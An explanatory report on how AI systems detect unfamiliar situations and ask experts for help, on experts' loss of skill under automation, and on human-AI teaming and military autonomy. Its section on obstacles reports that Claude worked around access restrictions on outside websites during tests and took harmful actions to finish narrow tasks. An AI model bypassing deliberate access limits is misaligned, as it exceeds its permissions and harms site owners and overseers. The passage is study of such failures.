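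### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

Most detectors score each input for strangeness and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using familiar data alone. If they choose the 95th percentile of scores for familiar inputs, about 5% of them will cause an alarm.

The simplest score is the model's lack of confidence, but a model can be confident even about an input unlike anything in its training data, such as an invoice given to a triage aid. Another approach uses a neural network to convert each input into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, and measures how far it is from the representations of familiar inputs. One such method, Deep SVDD, trains a network to place the representations of familiar inputs inside the smallest possible sphere and uses the distance from the centre as the score.

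Detectors can also use reconstruction error, which is the difference between an input and the copy a network makes by compressing and rebuilding it. A network trained only on photographs of cats and dogs might rebuild a cat well and a lorry badly. But a small object has little effect on the total error. If a coin covers 9 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image, or about 0.2%, a copy without the coin can still match the original almost perfectly.

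Distance has a similar weakness, because the representation may leave out the feature that changed. Suppose the triage aid's representation keeps age, pulse and temperature but drops recent travel, which never helped to predict urgency in training. A feverish patient who has just come from an outbreak abroad can have the same representation as a feverish patient with flu. The distance between them is then zero, so no threshold can separate them. Training a network only to predict urgency encourages this loss, because keeping other information doesn't improve its predictions on the training data.

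*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) shows how much the effect of a change can vary. In its tests, a system had to identify the animal species in wildlife photographs. The F1 score combines the share of species the system found with the share of its answers that were right. A perfect score is 1. The ranges cover two versions of the system.

| Change | Score under known conditions | Score after the change |
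|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.82–0.83 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Snow | 0.84–0.85 | 0.74 |
| Dawn or dusk | 0.84 | 0.47–0.49 |
| New combination of species | 0.82–0.85 | 0.46–0.60 |
| Night | 0.81 | 0.29–0.32 |
| New species | 0.84–0.88 | 0.05–0.07 |

These scores measure recognition rather than detection, and a system is unlikely to recognize a species it has no name for. The 720 feedback queries in the trials with new species evidently did little to help. The result for night photographs is more worrying in practice, because a change in the light alone reduced the system's score by more than half.

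Even a perfect representation has limits. If familiar and unfamiliar situations can produce the same inputs, the detector has to treat those inputs the same way in both cases. For any detector,

share of unfamiliar inputs missed + share of familiar inputs flagged ≥ overlap between the two

If the readings of patients with a new disease overlap by 40% with those of ordinary patients, a detector that flags 5% of ordinary patients must miss at least 35% of the new ones.

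Detectors of rare new situations also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 patients have a new disease, and a detector catches 95 of them while flagging 5% of the rest. Doctors receive 5,090 alarms, of which fewer than 2% are real, and may well start to ignore the alarms.

Training a detector for unfamiliar situations is hard because developers have only familiar examples to train it on. Whatever inputs the detector accepts as familiar, a new kind of situation could produce inputs just like them. In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn a nearly optimal detector for every possible kind of unfamiliar input, although learning is possible under narrower conditions. Plaut and colleagues' proofs also assume such a condition, that similar situations carry similar risks.

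### An agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Running right earned the same reward as going for the coin, so training gave the agents no reason to prefer the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. These agents could still get past the obstacles skilfully, but they were pursuing the wrong goal.

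Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking an expert could prevent this. Their learner had trained with the coin at the far right, and their expert was a program trained on levels with the coin in random places. Each request gave the learner one action from the expert. The researchers ran every method on 1,000 levels, starting with five triggers based on the learner's choice of action:

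- a low probability for its most likely action
- a low raw score for that action, before conversion into a probability
- a low probability for the action it actually picked
- a low raw score for the action it picked
- high entropy, which means that it spread its probability widely over many actions

The learner reached the coin more often with any of the five triggers than without help, even when it asked very rarely. No trigger was clearly better than the others. But the learner mostly asked after its mistake. It ran past the coin to the wall where the coin used to be, and only then asked repeatedly.

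How often the learner asked for help also suggests that it hardly reacted to the moved coin. The researchers set the thresholds for asking from its behaviour in the training levels. One threshold, for example, was the confidence it had fallen below 20% of the time. With that threshold, it also asked about 20% of the time in the new levels. If the coin's new position had made it much less confident overall, it would have asked more often.

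Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD. With the game image as input, it did only slightly better than the five triggers, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better with the learner's own representation, which made it the best detector. But a learner that asked at random moments did about as well as this detector and significantly better than the five triggers. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came before the learner had passed the coin. The gain therefore came from the expert's help and had little to do with when the learner chose to ask.

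To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two programs on the new levels to decide when the learner should ask for help. Both did far better than every other method and also beat the expert playing alone. The program that received the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the learner's representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Its rule was useful but ignored the coin, which suggests that the learner's representation didn't include the coin. Neither program is practical, because designers can't train on situations they haven't foreseen.

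The study tested the learner in one game, with a program as the expert, and didn't account for the burden of asking for help. The learner never trained on the answers it received, so its need for help could not fall.

More varied training can prevent this mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained on levels with the coin anywhere in the last 20% learned to reach coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned the right goal by continuing to train in the new levels without reward information. Varying the coin's position is easy once somebody realizes that it matters, but requests for help are most valuable for changes that nobody thought to include in training.

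### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

In 2019, DARPA announced Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme on AI systems that can adapt when their environment changes. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator asked how an AI system would cope if the rules of chess changed mid-game. Self-driving cars could learn from tens of millions of miles of driving data, but the armed forces could not collect similar data for off-road vehicles in hostile territory. Senator wanted a machine to recognize that the world had changed, work out how, adapt its response, and update its model of the world.

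*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which ten teams built agents and six built tests. The programme kept the two groups strictly separate so that the changes in the tests would be a real surprise. The tests used Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, and CartPole, which simulates balancing a pole on a cart. Others involved recognizing images or human activities. By the end of the programme in 2023, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three of these settings and in a separate military one.

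*NovPhy* (2023) applied the same eight types to Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds at pigs with a slingshot. The table gives a chess example and an Angry Birds example of each type, along with the share of trials in which people and a program called Datalab correctly detected the change.

| Type of novelty | Change in chess | Change in Angry Birds | People | Datalab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
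| Objects | The board has more columns | A pig or block has a new colour | 100% | 65% |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | A fan blows objects sideways | 95% | 49% |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | An existing updraught gets stronger | 90% | 44% |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | The slingshot is on the other side | 100% | 27% |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player one | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 95% | 42% |
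| Environments | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | Gravity is reversed | 96% | 44% |
| Goals | A player must capture one of each kind of piece to win | The updraught starts pushing objects down | 92% | 43% |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A storm starts after the first bird dies | 97% | 46% |

A trial began with normal games and switched to changed ones without warning. A detection counted as correct only if the agent raised no alarm before the switch. Evaluators also recorded how many changed games it played before it noticed. They measured recovery against an ordinary agent that had no means of handling novelty:

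recovery = agent's score after the change ÷ ordinary agent's score before it

advantage = agent's score after the change ÷ (agent's score + ordinary agent's score, both after the change)

If the ordinary agent wins 80% of games before the change and 40% afterwards, and the new agent wins 60% afterwards, recovery is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, and advantage is 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 60%. An advantage of 50% would mean that the two agents did equally well after the change.

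The 47 people who played Angry Birds detected 96% of the changes overall, nearly always in the first changed game. They took slightly longer to detect changes they could not see before shooting, such as the magnetic wood. Datalab detected about 45% and needed around eight games. Even a program that shot at random was credited with detecting 28%. These programs raised an alarm when their success rate shifted, so they typically had to fail several times before detecting a change, like the learner that asked for help at the wall. The comparison somewhat favoured people, who had fewer chances to raise a false alarm because they played at most four normal games before the change, while the programs played up to 40.

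Programs couldn't always handle a change even when they were told about it. Evaluators told seven other programs when the change had occurred, but none solved any of the tasks with the slingshot on the other side. They relied on a fixed planner that calculated shots for the usual arrangement. After practice, the best of them completed about 80% of tasks with a new colour of pig or block, a change that barely affected how they had to play.

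Results from Monopoly were more encouraging. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures in an independent evaluation of the programme's teams. It won 76% of its games against three standard opponents before any change to the game.

| Kind of change | Share of trials with correct detection | Games won after the change |
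|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as rents and mortgage rates | 75–90% | 62–94% |
| Positions and colour groups of properties | 32–52% | 75–82% |
| New classes of object or action | 40–48% | 29–71% |

The agent missed about half or more of the changes to the positions and colour groups of properties, yet it won about as often as before. It evaluated the possible results before each move using the current rents, positions and groups, and it read much of this information directly from the game. It could therefore play well on a rearranged board without recognizing the change. It did worst on the hardest new classes, where it won 29% of games while the best rival team won 43%.

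Across the programme, Holder and colleagues likewise report that agents' recovery did not depend directly on detecting changes accurately, and that being able to describe a change did little to help them adapt to it. These results are useful for a machine that must manage alone, but they are a warning for one that relies on asking for help. Such a machine can cope well with many changes it doesn't notice, and then fail to ask when it meets one it can't handle.

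SAIL-ON aimed for machines that could adapt by themselves in real time, without developers retraining them, although DARPA described this ability as necessary for partnership with people. To prepare for military tests, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, matched the kinds of novelty that armed forces might meet to a general classification, so that they could measure agents in military settings with the same techniques as in the laboratory. Holder and colleagues list eight performance measures, none of which assesses whether an agent stops to ask a person for help at the right moment.

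### Lifelong learning and added logic

Adapting to a new situation can make a machine worse at old ones. If developers retrain the triage aid only on winter patients, the changes that improve its handling of flu may overwrite what it learned about heatstroke. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It was a central concern of DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) programme, which, according to Holder and colleagues, studied both algorithms and the biological basis of learning.

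One remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training data, and another is to limit changes to the parts of the network that matter most for earlier tasks. To find out whether a remedy works, developers have to retest the machine on old tasks after it learns each new one. A machine that forgot what experts had taught it would have to ask them again. If it forgot the answers but stayed confident, it wouldn't ask for the help it needed.

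Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a DARPA programme that combines neural networks with explicit logic, aims to make machines more reliable outside their training data. For example, a drone's vision network might report the same lorry at two places 50 kilometres apart within a minute. A network that processes each image separately might assign high confidence to both reports. A rule giving the maximum speed of a lorry would expose the contradiction and give the drone a reason to ask an operator, even if that lorry and landscape were new to it. But the rule helps only if it remains true in the new situation and somebody thought to include it.

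DARPA budgeted $9.6 million for ANSR in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, according to Forecast International, which infers that the programme is probably near completion. It argues that DARPA would not need such programmes if current methods had already produced reliable machine partners. The funding is reasonable evidence that DARPA considered the problem unsolved, but it doesn't show whether adding logic solves it.

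### When the machine lacks the concept

Sometimes a machine notices that something is wrong but has no way to represent the cause. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a machine that manages a barley farm. It has learned which grain and fertilizer to use, but one year many of the crops come out deformed. A neighbouring farmer explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The machine's model had not included fungus or the option of spraying fungicide, and it would probably never have discovered either by planting more barley.

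An expert can therefore provide a new concept as well as the right action. The machine has to add fungus to its model, connect it to temperature and crop quality, and add fungicide to its options. It has no record of how much fungus there was in earlier years. In simulations, the researchers' learner reached the best policy even when it started without concepts essential to the task.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends this to tasks with many steps. The expert should interrupt only when enough time has passed since the last piece of advice, the learner is doing badly enough, and a better action exists. The paper proves that the learner eventually comes close to the best possible behaviour. The proof assumes that the expert knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake, which isn't true of any doctor in the first weeks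 of a new disease.

### Whether broad training leaves anything new

A language model's training data can include a large share of the world's published text, which describes far more situations than any triage aid or game-playing agent will meet. These may include tropical diseases that a hospital in Norway has never treated. It is plausible, as some people conclude, that very few kinds of situations are new to such a model, but the model can still fail to recognize when one of them is occurring.

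Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested this with agents that do tasks by typing commands on a computer. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve and changed one thing that its solution relied on. For example, if the solution saved a file in a folder, they might make that folder read-only. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a revised one worked. They did not tell the agents about the change.

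Across 140 pairs of original and changed tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% on the originals to 53.4% on the changed versions. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Success on the original tasks poorly predicted how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the originals (94.5% versus 92.7%) but much lower on the changed versions (61.9% versus 74.7%).

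Read-only folders are common and surely appeared in these models' training data. When the researchers told the models what had changed, but not what to do about it, the models regained on average 71.7% of the success they had lost. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to identify the change rather than from being unable to respond to it.

The agents also sometimes noticed a problem without understanding it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed. These agents had nobody to ask for help, but an agent that recognizes a problem it can't diagnose is in a good position to ask.

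The tests exaggerate how often agents fail in ordinary use, since the researchers selected changes that would break a working solution. They also used GPT-5.5 to create the changes and to judge the agents' progress. Companies have since released stronger models, and GPT-5.5 lost only 9.1 percentage points on another set of tasks, so the gap may be shrinking. Still, the results suggest that even broadly trained agents can face situations they aren't prepared for. Broad training supplies much of the knowledge needed to adapt, but it can't show in advance which of an agent's assumptions will fail on a particular computer.

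Training on changed tasks helps models handle them. Ordinary practice raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. When half of the practice tasks contained changes, its score on changed tasks reached 29.5%. That score rose to 37.9% when the model also had to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. The same method generated the changes for practice and testing, so the improvement may not extend to very different changes.

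### Obstacles that should stop a machine

In the read-only folder example, Singh and colleagues say the agent has adapted successfully if it restores its own write permission and finishes the task. This is reasonable if the folder was locked by accident. If an administrator locked it on purpose, the agent should stop and ask, but the folder may look the same in both cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes real cases of this problem. During tests and internal work, Claude took actions it should not have taken on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the security incidents it disclosed over the summer.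 Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have prevented these actions, because the models had information that should have changed their behaviour. Access limits and paywalls are familiar to a language model, and an agent that works around one has usually detected it. In the earlier security incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

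Training agents to overcome unexpected obstacles could make this worse if it rewards them only for finishing the task. Singh and colleagues did not test this, but they propose environments that would check whether agents respect access limits as well as complete the task.

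## What happens to the experts as they are asked less

A machine that recognizes a case it can't handle still needs a person who can handle it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes such people harder to find, because it takes away the work that keeps them skilled. The paper was about industrial plants and aircraft where automatic controls ran normal operations and a human operator took over when something went wrong. The doctors who answer a triage aid's questions are in much the same position.

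### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. The operators then spend most of each shift watching the process and control it by hand only in unusual conditions.

Experts' skill fades as they are asked less. An experienced operator can bring a reactor smoothly to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After months of watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may control the reactor like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustments. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often.

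Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time for this. Watching the displays is a poor substitute, because even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly changes. Some plants made operators keep a log of the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

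Operators therefore tend to be least prepared when they are most needed. They take over when something has gone wrong at the plant, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

Suppose ten doctors share the referrals from a hospital's triage aid, which processes 1,000 patients a month. In the first month, the aid refers 700 ordinary patients and 100 difficult ones, or 80 per doctor. In the twelfth month, it refers only the 100 difficult ones, or ten per doctor. If an ordinary patient takes three minutes and a difficult one takes 12, referrals fall by 88% but the doctors' total time falls by only 64%, from 55 hours a month to 20. The doctors also no longer see the ordinary patients who would show them what is normal.

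This loss of skill can also cause further loss. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a question, the aid should refer a patient when its own chance of error is more than one percentage point above the doctor's. Suppose lack of practice raises the doctors' error rate from 2% to 6%. The threshold then rises from 3% to 7%, so an aid that tracks the doctors' errors is right to refer fewer patients because the doctors have become worse, and the doctors get even less practice. An aid that relies on old records keeps the 3% threshold, so it continues to refer patients whom it would misjudge 5% of the time to doctors who now misjudge 6% of them.

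Bainbridge concluded that the automated systems that need people least often may have to spend the most on training them.

### Taking back control

Researchers have tested part of this argument by giving people an automated aid and then letting it fail. In an early navigation experiment, people took longer to make decisions after an expert system failed, and the delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation.

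Later researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation generally improved results while it worked but made them worse when it broke down and people had to take over. Nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and in five of them performance was worse with more automation. The harm seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, as when a triage aid goes from listing a patient's warning signs to recommending an urgency level. However, very few of the experiments measured how people coped with a breakdown after that change.

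Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. Also, most of the participants were students who had only just learned the task, so they had no long-held skill to lose. The experiments are better evidence that people lose track of a situation than that experts lose their skill over months or years.

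DARPA's EDGE programme (Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility) addresses this loss of awareness through the design of displays and controls. It aims to give designers tools to measure and support operators' understanding of a situation, instead of only reducing their workload. The two aims can conflict. A display that shows only the machine's conclusion is quick to read, but it gives the operator little information to work with if the conclusion is wrong.

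### Evidence that skills decline

The best-known evidence that experts who work with AI lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible adenomas on the screen during colonoscopies. It was active only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the unaided examinations from the roughly three months before and after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided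 examinations before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the software caused the drop, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

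With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either they had become less careful even when the software was helping, or there were fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so if the doctors were missing more adenomas, they were probably missing mostly the less dangerous ones.

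Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the decline, because the doctors performed nearly as many unaided examinations in the second period as in the first, and many more examinations in total. If the software caused the decline, it probably did so by changing how closely they looked. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated and focused without it. This problem differs from the one Bainbridge described and could appear much sooner.

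A longer study in Japan found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, after it had installed similar software in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with the software to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in unaided examinations, and those with low rates stayed about the same. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and was not randomized.

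The Japanese study lasted longer and included more doctors, but it covered only one centre. The Polish study covered four centres during an unusual few months. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal, which seems right. That result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't show that skill loss is common or lasting.

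Accountants provide an example closer to Bainbridge's argument. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Those accountants had at least learned the tasks once, but Bainbridge also worried about people who never would. The automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had previously run them by hand, which the next generation would not have done. In a randomized trial by Anthropic, also described by Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a basic programming task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors.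 The trial covered only one short task, so it shows that they learned less from that task, not that they lost skills they already had. But a junior doctor who joins the hospital in the triage aid's twelfth month could learn less every day, because the aid already sorts the ordinary patients from whom earlier doctors learned.

### Overreliance and underuse

A skilled expert can still give bad help by following the machine when it is wrong (overreliance) or ignoring it when it is right (underuse).

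Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even long experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. However, real systems make far fewer mistakes, and these figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

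People can also be misled when a machine raises no alarm. In another study in the review, ten breast-screening readers examined the same mammograms with and without AI. Working alone, the readers typically detected 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with its help they detected only 39%. A doctor might also look less carefully at a patient if the triage aid lists no warning signs.

It is unclear how far training can prevent this. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Doctors seem to be misled about as easily by wrong advice from a human expert, so the problem may lie in how people take advice in general.

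Underuse is harder to identify. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The doctors evidently missed much of what the model could offer, but the trial didn't establish why. They may have dismissed good suggestions or asked the model the wrong questions.

Ignoring a machine can also be sensible. American hospitals were already using a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers later found that only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who had learned to ignore the alerts would usually have been right, but would also have missed the correct ones.

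Bainbridge describes an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were present. This gave the operators practice, though the managers would presumably have called it underuse of the automation. Bainbridge mentions it as a sign of how much the operators valued their skill.

### When people and AI do better together

Overreliance and underuse help explain why adding a person to a good AI system often makes its decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.64 is 6.4 points.

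| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people alone did better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |

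People usually did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably isn't. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

Two tasks from the same series of experiments show this pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help, which was still four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

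While a learner is worse than the expert, the expert's review improves its decisions. If the learner improves with the expert's help until it is clearly better, the same review may add more mistakes than it removes, even if the expert has lost no skill.

A good machine may still benefit from asking for help. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. A triage aid instead decides some cases alone and refers the rest. It can be better than the doctors overall but worse on the patients it refers. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. In these, the combination did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but with so little data the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

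Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same research group, covers 1,955 comparisons. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This loss is larger than the 0.23 in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that the results for people with AI have become worse.

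In medicine, whether people and AI work well together seems to depend on whether the people catch the machine's mistakes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined seven studies of doctors and AI. In three, doctors and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI did better than unaided doctors, and the doctors failed to correct its mistakes.

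People may also need more chances to learn how the machine fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected to examine whether the usual design of such experiments explains some of the poor results. Participants who never find out which decisions were right can't learn when to trust the AI. Hospital doctors have the same problem if nobody tells them what happened to the patients they sent home.

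Another approach is to collect the judgments separately and then combine them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI made different mistakes. Suppose two doctors are each right 80% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of the three is then right about 91% of the time. If the doctors see the AI's answer first and tend to follow it, they tend to repeat its mistakes, and much of this benefit disappears.

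DARPA's ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) studied how AI might help a team work together. People searched a damaged building for victims in a version of the video game Minecraft, while AI agents tried to work out what each person knew and intended in order to give useful advice. These missions can show whether advice helps a team at the time, but they are too short to show whether its members keep their skills. Another DARPA programme, EMHAT (Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams), uses generative AI to create simulated human teammates, which would let researchers look for weaknesses in a team before testing it with people. Simulated teammates are cheap and always available, but they are useful only if they make the mistakes that real people make. To predict what happens in the triage aid's twelfth month, a model of a doctor would have to include boredom,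 misplaced trust and years of lost practice.

### Keeping experts ready

An organization can prevent this by giving experts the practice that the machine no longer provides. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Doctors can't rehearse the first case of a new disease either, but they can practise on patients whose symptoms fit no familiar diagnosis.

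Doctors in both colonoscopy studies continued to do some examinations without AI. Their unaided performance fell in Poland but not in Japan. Regular unaided work may therefore be enough to maintain skill in some places but not others, though neither study compared doctors who had this practice with doctors who didn't. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to skill loss.

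A hospital could also have the triage aid refer some ordinary patients to the doctors at random. These patients could also be used to audit the aid, provided that the doctors judge them before seeing its answer, but practice takes more patients than an audit. If the aid sorts 900 patients a month on its own, a 5% sample gives each of the ten doctors only four or five extra patients a month, which is very little practice. A 20% sample gives each doctor 18. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Referring ordinary patients avoids that problem, since the doctors know that a referral doesn't always mean the case was too hard for the aid.

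Rotation would concentrate the practice. Each doctor might spend one month a year in a department that doesn't use the aid and sort every kind of patient there. Or two of the ten doctors could take all 100 referrals for a month, handling 50 each instead of ten. They would stay in better practice during that month but then go four months without referrals. The hospital would also have fewer doctors ready if many patients needed help at once. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the experiments on automation failure tested random referral or rotation, so the case for both rests on reasoning about how people learn.

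Some skills can safely lapse. Satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their own way, but most of them manage well without that skill. A human operator's skill also matters less if the machine can shut down when something goes wrong, or if a failure develops within seconds, too fast for a person to react. Bainbridge argued that the response must be automatic in the second case, and that nobody should build the plant if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

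Triage doesn't fit either exception. If the aid stops working, patients keep arriving and somebody has to sort them straight away. The hospital also needs doctors who can judge ordinary patients, because their judgment is its main way of checking whether the aid is still competent. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well clinicians work without AI and record how often they disagree with it. These measures still need testing, but they would reveal a decline in the doctors' skill before an emergency did.

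## How far the US military has handed decisions to machines

Like the hospital's doctors, fighter pilots could lose practice if software does more of their flying. Air combat is the best-documented case of the US military giving machines control of something people used to do. Since 2020, software has gone from winning simulated fights to flying an ordinary F-16, though with a pilot on board who can take over. Much less is publicly known about how far the military lets machines decide what to shoot at.

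### From a simulator to an F-16

In AlphaDogfight, a DARPA competition that ended in August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human pilot 5–0. It had learned by trial and error in simulation, and the pilot served only as an opponent. The simulator also gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which real sensors can't always provide, so it would probably have done worse in the air.

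The competition led into Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that aimed to let software handle close combat while the pilot managed the wider battle. This would work only if pilots trusted the software enough to stop watching it, so ACE tried to measure their trust. In early tests, a program generated steering commands and a safety pilot in the front seat of a training jet carried them out, so the pilot in the back felt as if the program was flying. The pilot in the back worked on a battle-management task while sensors recorded their physical reactions. Researchers compared the time the pilot spent on the task with how often they looked outside to check on the aircraft.

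Suppose a pilot spends 30 seconds of every minute checking the software on the first flight and 10 seconds on the tenth. The pilot's checking time has fallen by two-thirds, which a count of takeovers would not show. But it would fall just as much if the pilot had become complacent, so a measure of trust is useful only alongside a measure of the software's reliability.

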